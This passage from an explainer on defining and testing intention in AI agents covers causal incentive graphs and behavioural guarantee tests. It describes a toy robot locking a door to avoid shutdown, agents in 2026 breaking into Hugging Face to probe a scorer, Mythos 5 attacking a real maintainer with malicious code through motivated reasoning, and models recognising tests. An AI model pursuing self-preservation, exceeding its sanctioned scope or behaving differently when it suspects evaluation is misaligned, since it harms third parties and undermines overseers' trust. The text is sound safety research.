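Without beans or a running machine, the robot gets no coffee and wastes two units of effort. Without the lock, it still succeeds 80% of the time, so that plan is worth 8 − 2 = 6. If any one of these three outcomes were guaranteed, the robot could skip that step and the shorter plan would be worth 10 − 2 = 8. This is more than the full plan's 7, so the robot intended all three outcomes. It also intended the coffee, because doing nothing would be worth 10 if the coffee were guaranteed.

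Suppose the noise of the machine wakes a baby next door. Leaving out the machine would still be worth −2 if the baby were certain to wake, so waking the baby is a side effect. Ashton requires any definition of intent to treat necessary steps in this way, and calls the requirement *means-end consistency*.

The robot's utility doesn't include its own survival. It intends to stay on because it can't make coffee when it is off, and only in the setting where someone comes to switch it off. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) links this kind of goal to computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's hypothesis that advanced AI systems would pursue survival and computing power as means to their other goals.

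If we compare the full plan only with doing nothing, the test misses the robot's intention to stay on. With the beans and the running machine guaranteed, doing nothing would already be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so no minimal set includes staying on. An assessor looking for a particular instrumental goal should compare the plan with the same plan minus that step.

### An incentive to control a variable

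*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalises instrumental goals without mentioning what any particular agent intended. It considers whether it would matter to an agent if it could choose its effect on one variable separately from all its other effects. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) explains this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable, and the other has all the remaining effects. If the first copy affects the agent's utility, there is an *instrumental control incentive* on the variable.

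More exactly, suppose the agent observes *o*. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if every optimal policy σ satisfies

EU(σ, with *X* as under *d*, given *o*) ≠ EU(σ, given *o*)

for some decision *d*. On the left-hand side, the agent still follows σ, but we force *X* to take the value that *d* would have given it.

Bob observes nothing, and his only optimal policy is to burn the garage. Burning it is worth 30. Suppose he burns it but the insurance payment is what it would have been if he had left the garage alone. He then gets nothing and loses the garage, so burning is worth −10 rather than 30, and there is an incentive on the payment. If he burns the garage but the car survives, as it would have if he had left the garage alone, burning is still worth 30, so there is no incentive on the car.

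The guarantee test works the other way round, giving an alternative the outcome that the chosen policy would have produced.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if its own decision can affect that variable. Older work asked only whether the agent would benefit from being able to set the variable directly, which overstates the incentives that shape its choices. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, by this older standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if none of its moves could bring that about.

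### What the graph can rule out

An incentive or intention concerning a variable is possible only if the graph has a directed path, following the arrows, from the decision through that variable to the agent's utility. Everitt and colleagues proved this for incentives, and Ward and colleagues proved it for intentions under the 2024 definition.

In an example from Carey and colleagues, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The decision affects attendance, which affects the test results, so the lecturer might intend to change attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the decision doesn't affect illness, so the criterion rules it out. The criterion also rules out the reviews of the lecturer's latest paper, which neither depend on the decision nor affect the test.

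The criterion is *sound*, meaning that without such a path there can be no intention. To see why, suppose a minimal set of guaranteed outcomes includes a variable that is not on a path from the decision to the utility. There are two possibilities:

- If no path runs from the decision to the variable, it takes the same value whatever the agent does. Guaranteeing that value changes nothing.
- If no path runs from the variable to the utility, forcing it to take any value leaves the agent's utility unchanged.

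Either way, we could drop the variable and the remaining guarantees would still pass, so the set was not minimal after all.

The example of Ann's white furniture is consistent with this proof of soundness, although it is a counterexample to the corollary about outcomes that are the same under every policy. The shop would paint her walls to match whatever she ordered, yet guaranteeing the match made a difference once we had also guaranteed white walls. Her graph does have a path from the furniture to the match. If there were no path from her decision to the match, there could be none to anything upstream of the match, including the walls. Guaranteeing white walls would then have left them as they were, and the two guarantees could not have interacted.

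The criterion is also *complete*, meaning that for any graph with the required path, some choice of equations and probabilities produces an intention to affect the variable. The proof builds a model in which every variable on the path is 0 or 1 and copies the one before it, and everything else is constant. The agent then gets a utility of 1 by choosing 1 and a utility of 0 by choosing 0. If the variable in question is guaranteed to be 1, the later variables copy it and choosing 0 also yields a utility of 1. The agent therefore chose 1 in order to affect that variable. The same model has an instrumental control incentive, because forcing the variable to 0 while the agent chooses 1 reduces the agent's utility to 0.

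Completeness means that no other criterion could rule out more using the graph alone. To rule out more, an assessor needs to know something about the equations, the probabilities or the agent's policy.

### What a path leaves open

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a system that selects posts to maximise clicks. Their graph contains the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, the posts it shows, the user's opinions after seeing them, and the clicks. The later opinions and the clicks are the only other variables on a path from the choice of posts to the system's utility. We can therefore rule out an intention to change the original opinions, but not the later ones. For example, the system might get more clicks by making users more emotional, if that made their clicks easier to predict.

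The graph doesn't show whether the system would do this. Users' opinions may barely respond to posts, or emotional users may click less. Carey notes that researchers have not yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows one, and that the graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

This makes it risky to infer intentions from a system's design. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* assesses intent at the design level, counting an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's architecture. A graph of the design can rule out an outcome as a system's goal, but a path from that outcome to utility is not enough to show that it is a goal.

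An agent can cause harm without intending it, as in the example of Alice's car. To cover such harms, Carey defines an *impact incentive*, which is present if every optimal policy moves a variable more than a chosen distance from its value under some baseline policy. The graph permits an impact incentive whenever the decision has a path to the variable and a path to utility, even if the variable has no effect on utility. The variable representing the baby next door meets this condition.

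A missing path is also less reassuring when one variable can serve as a proxy for another. Designers could try to remove the incentive to change opinions by rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. Carey and colleagues warn that the prediction must not include the effect of changed opinions. If it does, the system may behave just as it would with the incentive.

### An incentive without an intention, and the reverse

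An instrumental control incentive is a property of a decision problem and its optimal policies, while an intention depends on the policy the agent actually followed. The tests for them can therefore give different results on the same graph.

Suppose the chance that someone will come to switch off the coffee robot is 5% instead of 20%. Making the coffee with the door unlocked is now the best plan, since it is worth 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 and locking the door first is worth 7. The robot still has an incentive to stay on, because its plan would be worth 8 instead of 7.5 if it stayed on as reliably with the door unlocked as with it locked. But that benefit is too small to justify the effort of locking the door, so the robot does nothing to keep itself on and therefore does not intend to stay on.

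An agent can also bring about an outcome it has an incentive to control without acting for the sake of that outcome. Alice's tote bag, for example, is worth 0.5 to her. When donating costs 5, it is worth 1.5 to her with the bag and 1 without it, so she has an incentive to control whether she gets the bag. But she did not intend to get it at that cost, because the bag could never change whether she donated or kept the money.

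Carey defines a second kind of intent that makes this difference easier to see. An agent has *subtractive intent* to cause an outcome if replacing it with the outcome under an alternative policy would make the chosen policy no better than that alternative. This is close to the removal test, but an incentive requires only that the policy's value changes, while subtractive intent requires it to fall at least as low as the alternative's. Without the bag, donating is still worth 1 and keeping the money is worth 0, so Alice has no subtractive intent to get the bag. Carey calls the kind of intent in the 2018 and 2024 definitions *additive*, and proves that both kinds have the same graphical criterion as the incentive.

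An agent can have an intention without a matching incentive when it does not follow an optimal policy. Suppose the robot's kitchen also has a jar of instant coffee, which is worth as much to the robot as espresso, takes 1 unit of effort to make, and needs neither beans nor the machine. If the chance of a visitor is again 20%, the best plan is to lock the door and make instant coffee, and this plan is worth 10 − 2 = 8. Having beans would add nothing to it, so there is no incentive on the beans. But a robot that has learned only how to make espresso will still get the beans, and compared with the same plan without them, it gets them in order to make coffee.

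The assessor has to choose which alternative to compare the plan with. If we compare the espresso plan with instant coffee, instant coffee is already better without any outcome being guaranteed, so no outcome counts as intended.

Intent and incentive can also differ because they usually describe different models. Carey points out that intent concerns the world as the agent believes it to be, whereas an incentive concerns the world as it is. When Bob had not noticed that his insurance had lapsed, he still intended to be paid, but the actual decision problem contained no incentive on the payment.

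### Whose graph, and which agent

To rule out an intention, an assessor therefore needs the graph of what the agent believed. Assessing incentives requires the actual graph, which somebody still has to know. Everitt and colleagues say this is less of a problem for designers, because many of the arrows follow from how they build the agent and its objective. The method works best for people who know what affects what but not by how much. Carey suggests that with enough experimental data, they might not need the graph, because they could calculate the safety properties directly. Some situations don't fit a fixed graph, because the causal relationships change as events unfold.

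A missing path rules out an intention even for an incompetent agent, because Ward and colleagues' soundness result applies to any policy. But predicting from an incentive that an agent will pursue something assumes that the agent can find a good policy. For example, the robot that knew only how to make espresso pursued beans that an optimal robot would have ignored.

It can also be unclear what to count as the agent. Carey, crediting the example to Paul Christiano, considers a *Q-learner*, a program that estimates the reward it can expect from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Its action changes the state of its environment, and the reward depends on the new state. If we treat the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, the new state lies on a path from its decision to its utility, so an incentive is possible. If we treat only the part that picks the action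 as the agent, its utility is the estimate. The new state then has no path to this utility and looks like a side effect. The program behaves the same way under both descriptions, and its effects on the environment may be just as finely adjusted to increase its reward. An assessor who finds no path should therefore check whether another reasonable boundary for the agent would create one.

### Several decisions

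The proofs cover a single decision. For an agent that acts several times, *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes two ways to apply them. One is to treat the choice of an entire policy as the decision, as Ward and colleagues do, but then we can no longer say which decision an incentive belongs to. The other is to analyse one decision at a time while holding the policies for the other decisions fixed. This gives a separate answer for each decision, but it ignores that the other policies might adapt.

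Carey's example of a combination lock shows why the other decisions matter. The lock opens only if the agent sets both digits to 9, and opening it is worth 1. If the first digit is set to 9, there is an incentive on the second digit because it determines whether the agent gets 1 or 0, but if the first is set to 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so there is no incentive on it. Carey therefore distinguishes incentives that are present under every policy, every optimal policy, at least one optimal policy, and at least one policy of any kind.

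The single-decision criterion can still rule out all four. To apply it to one decision, we treat the other decisions as chance variables and look for a path through the variable in question. If no such path exists, that decision creates no instrumental control incentive on the variable under any policy for the other decisions. Carey states this result for incentives but does not extend it to intent.

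Cano Córdoba handles sequences of actions without a graph. In the thesis, an agent is committed to a goal if, from some point on, the agent's intention quotient for that goal stays high and falls substantially only once the agent believes it has achieved the goal or cannot achieve it. The coffee robot's quotient for getting beans could fall once the robot had them, while its quotient for making coffee stayed high until the cup was full.

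### Several agents

Other agents create a harder problem because they can respond to a policy as well as to an action. In the coffee robot's model, the chance of a visitor is fixed. But suppose the person in the next room learns that the robot always locks the door, and unplugs the robot before it reaches the kitchen. The robot's policy has then affected the person's behavior before the robot has acted, and the graph has no arrow for this effect. Carey warns that such effects could create incentives even where the single-agent criterion rules them out. Assuming that the other agents act strategically could also rule out incentives that the criterion allows, because the assumption limits how those agents can behave. Carey leaves the full analysis to future work.

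Research since then has mostly concerned how to model such situations. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains how to extend single-agent influence diagrams to include an adversary that also makes strategic decisions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) adds a second agent to a standard example of a mouse looking for cheese. Both agents move at the same time and each one's utility depends on both moves, so finding either agent's best move requires knowing the other's. A common response is to look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies where no agent could gain by changing only its own policy. But some games have several equilibria, and an outcome could be instrumentally useful to an agent in one and useless in another.

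Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, convert a causal model into a game in which each move is an intervention on a variable that one of the agents controls. They then use Halpern and Pearl's account of causation to work out what the agents' strategic decisions bring about. This provides the causal part of a test for intention, but to tell which of those effects an agent intended, an assessor would also need the agent's utilities and its beliefs about what the other agents would do.

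## Testing a system by fixing an outcome and watching what it does

A causal graph can rule out some of a system's possible intentions, but it cannot show which of the remaining ones the system has. With software, an assessor can often find out more by restoring the starting conditions, changing one fact and seeing whether the program still does the same thing. Nobody can run this test on Bob, because it would mean taking him back to the morning of the fire and promising him the insurance money whatever he does.

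Ward and colleagues turn this into a test:

1. Put the system in a situation and record what it does.
2. Pick an outcome of that behaviour, and change the situation so that the outcome will happen anyway.
3. Run the system again.
4. Compare the two runs. A change in behaviour is evidence that the system had acted for the sake of the outcome.

To make this exact, they represent an agent as a *policy oracle*, a function that takes any intervention on the causal model and returns the policy the agent would then follow. Write Γ for the oracle, M for the original model and π for Γ(M), the policy the agent follows there. The agent *behaviourally intends* to cause an outcome if that outcome belongs to a set **Y** for which

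Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with **Y** as under π in its chosen settings),

and no smaller set of outcomes or settings would change the policy.

An observed change of policy thus replaces the 2024 definition's comparison of expected utilities. The assessor doesn't need to know the agent's utilities or choose a reference set, because the agent's behaviour shows which alternative it prefers once the outcome is guaranteed. The drawback is that the definition covers a great many systems. A thermostat leaves the heating off if the room is going to be warm anyway, so under this definition it behaviourally intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that anything that adapts can count as having intent. They think it is more appropriate to attribute intent to a system the better it can be described as maximising utility.

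### When behaviour reveals the agent's reasons

Ward and colleagues' theorem that behavioural and subjective intention coincide makes two assumptions about the agent. The agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it follows a best policy under every intervention, and it departs from its alternative policy only when doing so is strictly better.

Bob's case shows how the proof works. Suppose we guarantee him the insurance payment and he stops burning the garage. The guarantee gives him only what burning would have brought him, so burning is still worth 30. Since he always follows a best policy, leaving the garage alone must now be worth at least 30. This meets the condition in the guarantee test, so he intended to get the payment.

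The argument also works in the other direction. If he passes the guarantee test, leaving is worth at least 30 once the payment is guaranteed. If it is worth more than 30, as it is here (40), an optimal agent will stop burning. If it were worth exactly 30, an optimal agent could either leave or keep burning, and the proof needs the assumption about ties to conclude that he would leave.

Ties can easily arise. If watering her plants takes no effort, Alice loses nothing by watering them even when they are sure to grow. She might keep watering them out of habit, and the test would then miss her purpose. The assumption also excludes the video recommender, because a system that required a strict gain would never have chosen addictive content over content that matched each viewer's taste.

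Optimality under every intervention is a much stronger assumption, partly because the agent has to know about the intervention. If the insurer secretly decided to pay Bob whatever happened, Bob would still light the match, and an observer would wrongly conclude that he wasn't doing it for the money. In the formal definition, the oracle receives the intervention as an input. In practice, someone has to tell the system that the outcome is guaranteed, and telling it may affect its behaviour in other ways.

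### The demonstrations of 2024

Ward and colleagues tried the test on two older kinds of system. One was a program that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. By default, the coin is at the right-hand end of the level. A program trained on such levels might be trying to reach the coin or the end of the level, and ordinary play looks the same either way.

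Earlier experimenters had put the coin directly in front of the program, which still carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many different places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin. Strictly speaking, putting the coin nearby only makes it very easy to get, whereas a true guarantee would give the program the coin whatever it did.

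The other system was GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

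GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana" in a word game. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting if the user had suggested an apple. So it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

Ward and colleagues then added the condition that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote a plan to get the user to say "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once the user had done so. They take this as evidence of an instrumental goal, like the coffee robot's. But this differs slightly from the evidence the test calls for, which is a fresh run in which the user is already guaranteed to say "monkey" from the start. Here the user said "monkey" during the conversation, so GPT-4 may just have gone on to the next step of its plan.

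Each of these GPT-4 results comes from a single exchange, with no count of how often the same thing happened in repeated runs. The results illustrate how to apply the definition, but they don't measure how reliably GPT-4 had any of these intentions.

### A refusal with two explanations

In the last example, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a text containing dangerous instructions, and it did. When the user added a sentence claiming to already know the information, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to give the user that knowledge, because guaranteeing the knowledge changed what GPT-4 did.

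Ward and colleagues offer two readings. On the first, GPT-4 did not recognise what the text was about until the added sentence named the subject, just as Louis did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle. If so, it did not intend to teach the user anything dangerous. On the second, GPT-4 understood the text all along, but the explicit mention of the subject made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. If so, it may have intended to pass on the knowledge when it made the first translation.

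The refusal is also odd for an agent whose purpose had been achieved. If GPT-4 had wanted the user to have the information, learning that the user already had it would have made a translation unnecessary, but not objectionable. The behavioural definition doesn't capture this difference because any change of policy counts, whatever the reason.

Two extra runs would help, one in which the user names the subject without claiming to know anything about it, and one in which the user claims to know what the text says without naming its subject. If GPT-4 refused only when the user named the subject, the guarantee had nothing to do with the refusal. It would still be unclear whether naming the subject had changed GPT-4's beliefs or its priorities. An assessor could look for evidence by asking a separate copy of GPT-4 what the original text was about.

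### Controls for a changed prompt

A model can also recognize an added sentence as part of a test. A message that settles exactly what the assessor is interested in may look artificial, even though real users do mention ambulances. Replies can also change by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model recommends aspirin in half of its replies, whatever the user says about ambulances. One run before the change and one run after it would then differ with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so half of such tests would wrongly indicate an intention.

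The ambulance test would be better if it ran each message many times and included messages that change the wording without guaranteeing help. The figures below are invented and assume 50 runs of each message.

| Sentence added by the user | Purpose of the message | Replies urging the user to get help |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 48 |
| An ambulance is already on the way. | Fixes the outcome | 6 |
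| Paramedics will be here in five minutes. | Paraphrase | 9 |
| My neighbour's taxi is already on the way. | Fixes an irrelevant outcome | 47 |
| There is an ambulance station on my street. | Mentions ambulances only | 45 |

Guaranteeing help reduces the number of such replies by 42, or by 39 in the paraphrase. Fixing an irrelevant outcome reduces it by 1, and merely mentioning the ambulance station reduces it by 3. From these results, we could say with some confidence that the model urged the user to get help because help was not yet coming. We could not say this if mentioning the ambulance station had brought the number down to 10.

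Suspicion is harder to control for, because every version of the message might arouse it. One approach is to make the test resemble ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the models tested could reliably tell apart from real use. The scenarios varied features such as how much autonomy the model had and whether it faced replacement. Varying one feature at a time can show whether the behaviour depends on it, much as fixing an outcome does.

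### Changing the situation instead of the outcome

Cano Córdoba's method starts from a recorded incident and gives no guarantees. It calculates an intention quotient by comparing the agent's policy with the best and worst policies for causing the incident. This is a problem because the agent may have had very little influence over what happened.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out just in front of a driverless car. The policy most likely to cause a collision would do so with probability 0.99 and the least likely with probability 0.97, so the car's agency is only 0.02. If the car's own policy gives 0.99, its intention quotient is 1, but this is very weak evidence that it was trying to hit anyone. The thesis's method therefore generates *counterfactual traces*, altered versions of the recorded sequence of events, and looks for ones in which the agent had more influence. If the pedestrian had stepped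 out earlier, the probability of a collision might have been 0.95 under the policy most likely to cause one, 0.05 under the least likely and 0.14 under the car's own. Agency is then 0.9 and the quotient is (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 0.1, so the car was mostly avoiding pedestrians when it could.

The same method can separate outcomes that always went together in the original situation. Bob's quotient was 1 for both getting the money and destroying Alice's car. Suppose we generate a trace in which the car is parked down the street, where Bob could set fire to it separately. If he still burns only the garage, his quotient stays at 1 for the money but falls to 0 for the car.

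An assessor who changes the situation in this way doesn't have to tell the agent that an outcome is guaranteed. But to calculate the quotient, the assessor needs to know how likely the event would be under the best and worst policies. This is feasible for a car in a simulated street, but much harder for a language model with internet access.

### Agents that do not model the world

The test described so far relies on the agent being able to work out what a guarantee implies. Many programs have no internal model for predicting the effects of their actions, and just repeat what has worked in the past. Ashton and Franklin argued in 2025 that such agents can have intentions too.

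When an agent learns by trial and error, the result of a behavioural test depends on whether we let it learn between runs. Suppose a coffee robot has learned that making coffee is worth 7 if it locks the kitchen door first and 6 if it doesn't. If we then guarantee that nobody will switch it off, it will keep locking the door at first, because its stored values haven't changed. But if it sometimes tries leaving the door unlocked, its value for doing so will gradually rise to 8, and it will stop locking the door. The robot therefore seems to intend to stay on if we test it after this extra training, but not if we test it immediately.

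The theorem cannot settle which result is right, because it covers only robustly optimal agents. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent close to that ideal must have something like a causal model of its environment. The immediate test shows that the robot isn't using the fact that it is safe, while the later test shows that the habit of locking the door persisted because of its effects. The second result may reflect what training selected for more than any purpose the robot had on the day. An assessor should at least report whether the system could learn between runs. The CoinRun verdicts need the same qualification, because a program that ignored a nearby coin might have changed course after more training.

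### Inferring motives from a record

Sometimes nobody can rerun the system. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

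The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of a message board that about 1,200 agents had used without permission. They could not query the research model that ran about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said this model was unavailable even to its own researchers. The agreed scope also left out whether the agents would have done something more harmful in different circumstances. So the investigators had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents had written and done.

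About 700 agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that their main motive seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer would mark the exercises, more than to steal the answers. Part of the record resembles an accidental guarantee test. To pass an exercise, an agent had to submit a secret string called a flag. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found how to work out the flags for all their exercises. If they had wanted only the flags, they could have stopped there. They carried on because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method.

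The agents were mistaken. OpenAI's scorer did not read the transcripts, so they could have had perfect scores just by submitting the flags. As with Bob's lapsed insurance, the attack makes sense only in a model of what the agents believed, because in fact they had nothing to gain from it.

Another part of the record more closely resembles the removal test. One agent that directed much of the work on the message board hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs used in the exercises. When other agents looked for a connection and found none, the first agent seemed to lose interest in the attack.

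In both cases, though, other things changed at the same time, and nobody could rerun the events without the change. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents joined in partly because they thought the research would be useful and partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Without reruns, we can't tell whether either reason alone would have been enough.

The amount of material added to the uncertainty. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents, to read the transcripts. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that its summaries were too charitable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report, although the investigators say that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

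### Replaying an incident with different facts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was able to rerun the model after an incident in its own testing. In July 2026, it was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access when the model tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person with no connection to the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 test runs, so testers could easily have missed the problem with a single run.

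In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas". If it really believed they were part of the exercise, it was in a position similar to Louis's and did not intend to attack a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) set out to test this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

Agents that work on long tasks periodically replace their transcript with a summary of the work so far. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue, using a simulator to respond to its actions so that it could do no harm. In separate runs from the same point, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within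 the exercise's scope.

With about four additions on average, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The additions concerned the target's identity and did not secure anything the model might have been trying to achieve, so this is not a guarantee test, but it does bear on the model's purpose. Mythos 5 attacked just as readily when the maintainer was described as simulated, so it doesn't seem to have acted in order to harm a real person. By the removal test, that harm looks like a side effect that did not deter it. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably trying to complete its task, but they say this is difficult to analyse. A direct test would be to put the secret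 data the model was looking for into the summary and see whether it still attacked.

The study also raises a problem for modelling the agent's beliefs. When asked, Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was real, but while working on the task, it sometimes reasoned that he was simulated. Asking a separate copy what it believes, as we might do in the translation case, may therefore not reveal the beliefs the first copy acted on. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

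Mythos 5 often had bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning". The formal definitions treat an agent's beliefs and utilities as separate inputs. If what an agent wants affects what it believes, an intervention meant to change only its beliefs may not work, because the agent can reason its way back to its original beliefs.

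### Different reasons for holding back

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 0% to 8%.

Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but their reasoning suggests they held back for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. We could test this by removing the obstacles. If the stated reasons are the real ones, GPT-5.5 should start attacking and Opus 5.5 should not. Mythos 5 also mostly cited practical obstacles in the runs where it held back, so its 60% attack rate might have been higher if the attack had been easier.

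Even these results are hard to interpret, because the models sometimes suspected that the situation was artificial. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its reasoning that the exercise was a test of its alignment. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so its attacks may not show what it would do if it thought the responses were real.

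## How people infer intention and judge permissibility

Bob's neighbours would form a view about why he lit the match, even though nobody could rerun his morning. People often make such judgments, usually after seeing a single action and without knowing the agent's probabilities or utilities. An assessor is often in the same position and needs a way to infer an action's purpose from the action itself. People's judgments can also be used to check any definition meant to capture the ordinary concept of intention.

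### Working back from an action

The 2015 definition came with a model of how an observer does this. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suppose that the observer expects agents to choose more or less rationally, given what they want. The observer starts with a *prior*, a probability for each combination of desires and norms that the agent might have, and updates it after seeing the action, using Bayes' rule:

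P(*I*, *D*, *N* | *A*) = P(*D*, *N*) × P(*I* | *D*, *N*) × P(*A* | *I*) / P(*A*)

Here *A* is the action, *I* the agent's intention, *D* the agent's desires and *N* the norms the agent follows. The model approximates the answer by sampling. It draws desires and norms at random from the prior, works out the best plan for an agent who has them, and uses the removal test to find what that agent would intend. It keeps only the draws in which the plan matches the observed action. The observer's probability that the agent intended a harm is the share of these draws in which the agent intended it.

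Suppose a trolley is heading for five strangers, and Hank throws a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one. The observer considers three kinds of agent Hank might be. If he is well-meaning but a little erratic, he throws the switch with a probability equal to the fraction of the people who are on the main track, which is 5/6. If he wants as many deaths as possible, he throws it with probability 1/6. If he wants whoever is on the side track dead, he certainly throws it. The table also shows the reverse case, with one stranger on the main track and five on the side track.

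| Kind of agent | Prior | Prior × chance of throwing, five on main track | Prior × chance of throwing, one on main track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning | 0.85 | 0.85 × 5/6 = 0.708 | 0.85 × 1/6 = 0.142 |
| Wants as many deaths as possible | 0.10 | 0.10 × 1/6 = 0.017 | 0.10 × 5/6 = 0.083 |
| Wants those on the side track dead | 0.05 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.050 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.050 |
| Total | 1 | 0.775 | 0.275 |

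When Hank saves five people, the probability that he intended to kill is (0.017 + 0.050) / 0.775, or 9%. When he saves one and kills five, it is (0.083 + 0.050) / 0.275, or 48%. The prior is the same in both cases, but the second probability is higher because a well-meaning person would seldom sacrifice five people for one.

Now suppose the one person on the main track is Hank's brother. The observer thinks it 55% likely that a well-meaning Hank puts loved ones first, in which case his brother counts for as much as 30 strangers. (Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use these two values in their own model.) A well-meaning Hank would then throw the switch with probability 0.55 × 30/35 + 0.45 × 1/6 = 0.55. If the other two kinds of agent behave as before, the probability that he intended to kill the five falls from 48% to 22%. The observer also learns about Hank's norms. If he is well-meaning, the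 probability that he puts loved ones first rises from 55% to 86%.

### From intention to permissibility

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare three models of how people decide whether an action was permissible. One uses only the probability that the agent intended harm. Another uses only the number of lives saved minus the number lost. The third is a weighted average of the two, with a weight of 0.8 on intention and 0.2 on lives.

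Each simple model turns its input into a number between 0 and 1. If *x* is the probability that the agent did not intend harm, the intention-only score is 1 / (1 + exp(−7(*x* − 0.7))). If Δ is lives saved minus lives lost, the lives-only score is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3Δ)). Applied to Hank, the formulas give the following scores:

| Main track / side track | Intended to kill | Intention only | Lives only | Combined |
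|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five strangers / one stranger | 9% | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| One stranger / five strangers | 48% | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Brother / five strangers | 22% | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

The simple models give nearly the same results in the first two rows, so cases like these can't show whether people are judging intentions or counting lives. The results differ when the brother is involved, because the lives-only score doesn't depend on who the people are.

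Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited 100 participants online and gave them trolley stories in which a man named Hank could throw a switch to send the trolley from the main track to a side track. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. At least one track always held a single person, which made 11 arrangements. In all the results they report, Hank threw the switch. Participants answered yes or no to whether this was morally permissible, whether he did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They then used a slider to say whether Hank believed that all lives should be valued equally or that only loved ones should be valued.

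Participants found the throw more permissible the more people it saved and the fewer it killed. They found it less permissible when it killed the agent's brother than when it killed a stranger. They also found saving his brother less permissible the more strangers died as a result.

In every arrangement, participants were more likely to say that Hank acted in order to save than in order to kill, although he did both. They were most inclined to see an intention to kill when he saved no more lives than he took, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. When he saved his brother, they inferred that he put loved ones first, and they inferred this more strongly when he killed more strangers. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern. With the figures above, the probability that a well-meaning Hank puts loved ones first is 70% if he sacrifices one stranger, 77% if he sacrifices two and 86% if he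 sacrifices five.

The full model's predictions correlated with the average judgments at 0.97, and a version with three free parameters instead of five reached 0.95. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues plot the intention-only and lives-only predictions but don't report how well either fits, so we can't say how much the combination improved on intention alone. But the results for the brother count against the lives-only model.

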